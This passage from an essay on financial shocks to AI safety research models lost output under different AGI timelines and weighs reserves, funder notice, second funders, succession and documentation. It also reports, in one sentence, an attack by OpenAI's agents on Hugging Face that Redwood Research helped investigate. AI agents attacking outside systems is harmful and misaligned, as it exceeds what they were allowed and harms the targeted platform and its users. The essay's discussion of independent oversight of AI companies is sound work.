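These are estimates, and the ranges for the two financial shocks depend mostly on how fast other donors increase their giving. The shocks could also happen at the same time. If AI stopped improving in 2027, for example, the forecasters might lose credibility and the shares might lose value.

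### Two lost years before 2028 or before 2050

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028. Others don't expect general AI until around 2050. If a shock at the start of 2027 made AI risk work lose two years, it would lose 9% of the time until 2050, but all of the time until March 2028.

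Few shocks would stop all work for two years. Suppose instead that a shock cuts the field's output by 40% at the start of 2027, and output then recovers linearly to its previous trend over three years.

| | Share of work lost by the end of March 2028 | Share of work lost by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls at once | 32% | 2.6% |
| Output falls after a year of normal work | 8% | 2.6% |

A year of reserves or notice therefore prevents three-quarters of the loss before 2028, but almost none of the loss by 2050 unless a new funder appears during that year. If general AI is decades away, it matters far more whether the field recovers at all. By 2050, a permanent 10% drop in output would add up to almost four times as much lost output as this temporary 40% drop.

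The evidence for the early date became stronger in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up AI research there. According to The Indian Express, the report's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But the report covers only one company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI's date is a target that it may miss.

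If AI systems start doing most research, money could buy safety research without the long training people need, and a field might recover much faster than stem cell research did. This would help only groups with access to good enough systems. Anthropic employees who used the company's best unreleased model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Outside researchers can't use that model, so a shock that set them back a year could leave them further behind the companies they are trying to check.

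### Why AI safety may not follow the older cases

AI companies pay for much safety work themselves, so losing a donor would not affect their own teams. They also support some outside researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for instance, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. The donors' list therefore does not cover the whole field, and nobody seems to have published the companies' share. But credits cannot pay a salary, and companies can close a safety team, as OpenAI did in 2024. Companies are also a poor source of funding for investigations of themselves. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, and Coefficient supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A donor's exit would probably hurt independent checking most.

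The field is also young and growing fast, so it could return to its pre-shock level more easily than nuclear security could. MATS, a training programme that began with five fellows, now runs several cohorts a year with about 100 people in each. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman plans to hire up to 30 colleagues for a new AI safety institute by January 2027 and up to 100 by September 2027. But Coefficient has funded both, so its exit would cut jobs and training at once. Because the field is young, it also has few experienced managers, and a training course can't produce them in a year.

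A third difference is that AI changes faster than stem cells or arms control did. Much of what a departing expert knows may be out of date in two years, so losing people could mean losing less lasting knowledge. But the same speed makes a gap in the work more harmful, because companies and governments are choosing their rules and safety methods now. Coefficient Giving says that since early 2025 the main limits on technical safety work have been funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research directions. If that's right, losing money would hurt this field more now than in 2022.

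### What the precautions cost

Reserves protect a group against almost any financial shock, but they are expensive. A group that spends $5 million a year must set aside another $2.5 million to raise its reserves from six months of spending to 12. If it has a 10% chance of losing all of its income in the next year, the extra money pays on average for $250,000 of work that would otherwise stop, plus whatever the group saves by not rebuilding a team. The group can spend unused reserves later if advanced AI is decades away, but if research is automated in 2028, money still in the bank by then may have missed its best use. Six months seems a sensible minimum, with more for groups that rely on one donor.

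A funder's promise to give notice before it leaves offers similar protection without leaving money idle. A year's notice from Coefficient would commit it to about $600 million in AI grants after it had decided to leave. Two years' notice, roughly what MacArthur's final grants gave its grantees, would commit it to $1.2 billion. Until it decides to leave, the funder gives up only some flexibility. The promise is worth little if the funder goes bankrupt or its shares collapse, so grantees still need some reserves of their own.

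Adding a second funder takes time and involves fees. Lightcone Commons, for example, charges 5% on top of the grants it arranges. The best second funders have a different source of wealth from the first. Astralis says no single donor dominates its budget, and the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Political groups that can't accept some kinds of institutional money may need many small donors instead, which takes more staff but makes them less dependent on any one person.

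Training a successor is cheap for a group that spends $5 million a year. If a deputy in a $150,000 job spends a fifth of their time learning the leader's work, that costs $30,000 a year. The leader also has to share donors and contacts, and some leaders won't want to. Even very rich organisations neglect this. According to thezvi, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026, more than 50 people reported directly to him and the company had no succession plan.

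Writing down what people know takes time away from research. If everyone in a field of 1,100 people spent 5% of their time on it, that would take as much time as 55 full-time jobs. Groups can spend less time on this by recording only what a newcomer couldn't work out quickly, such as who the contacts are, why past grants failed and how to run a difficult test. Confidentiality also limits what they can share. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence behind them, so if its investigators left, researchers elsewhere could not take over from the public report alone.
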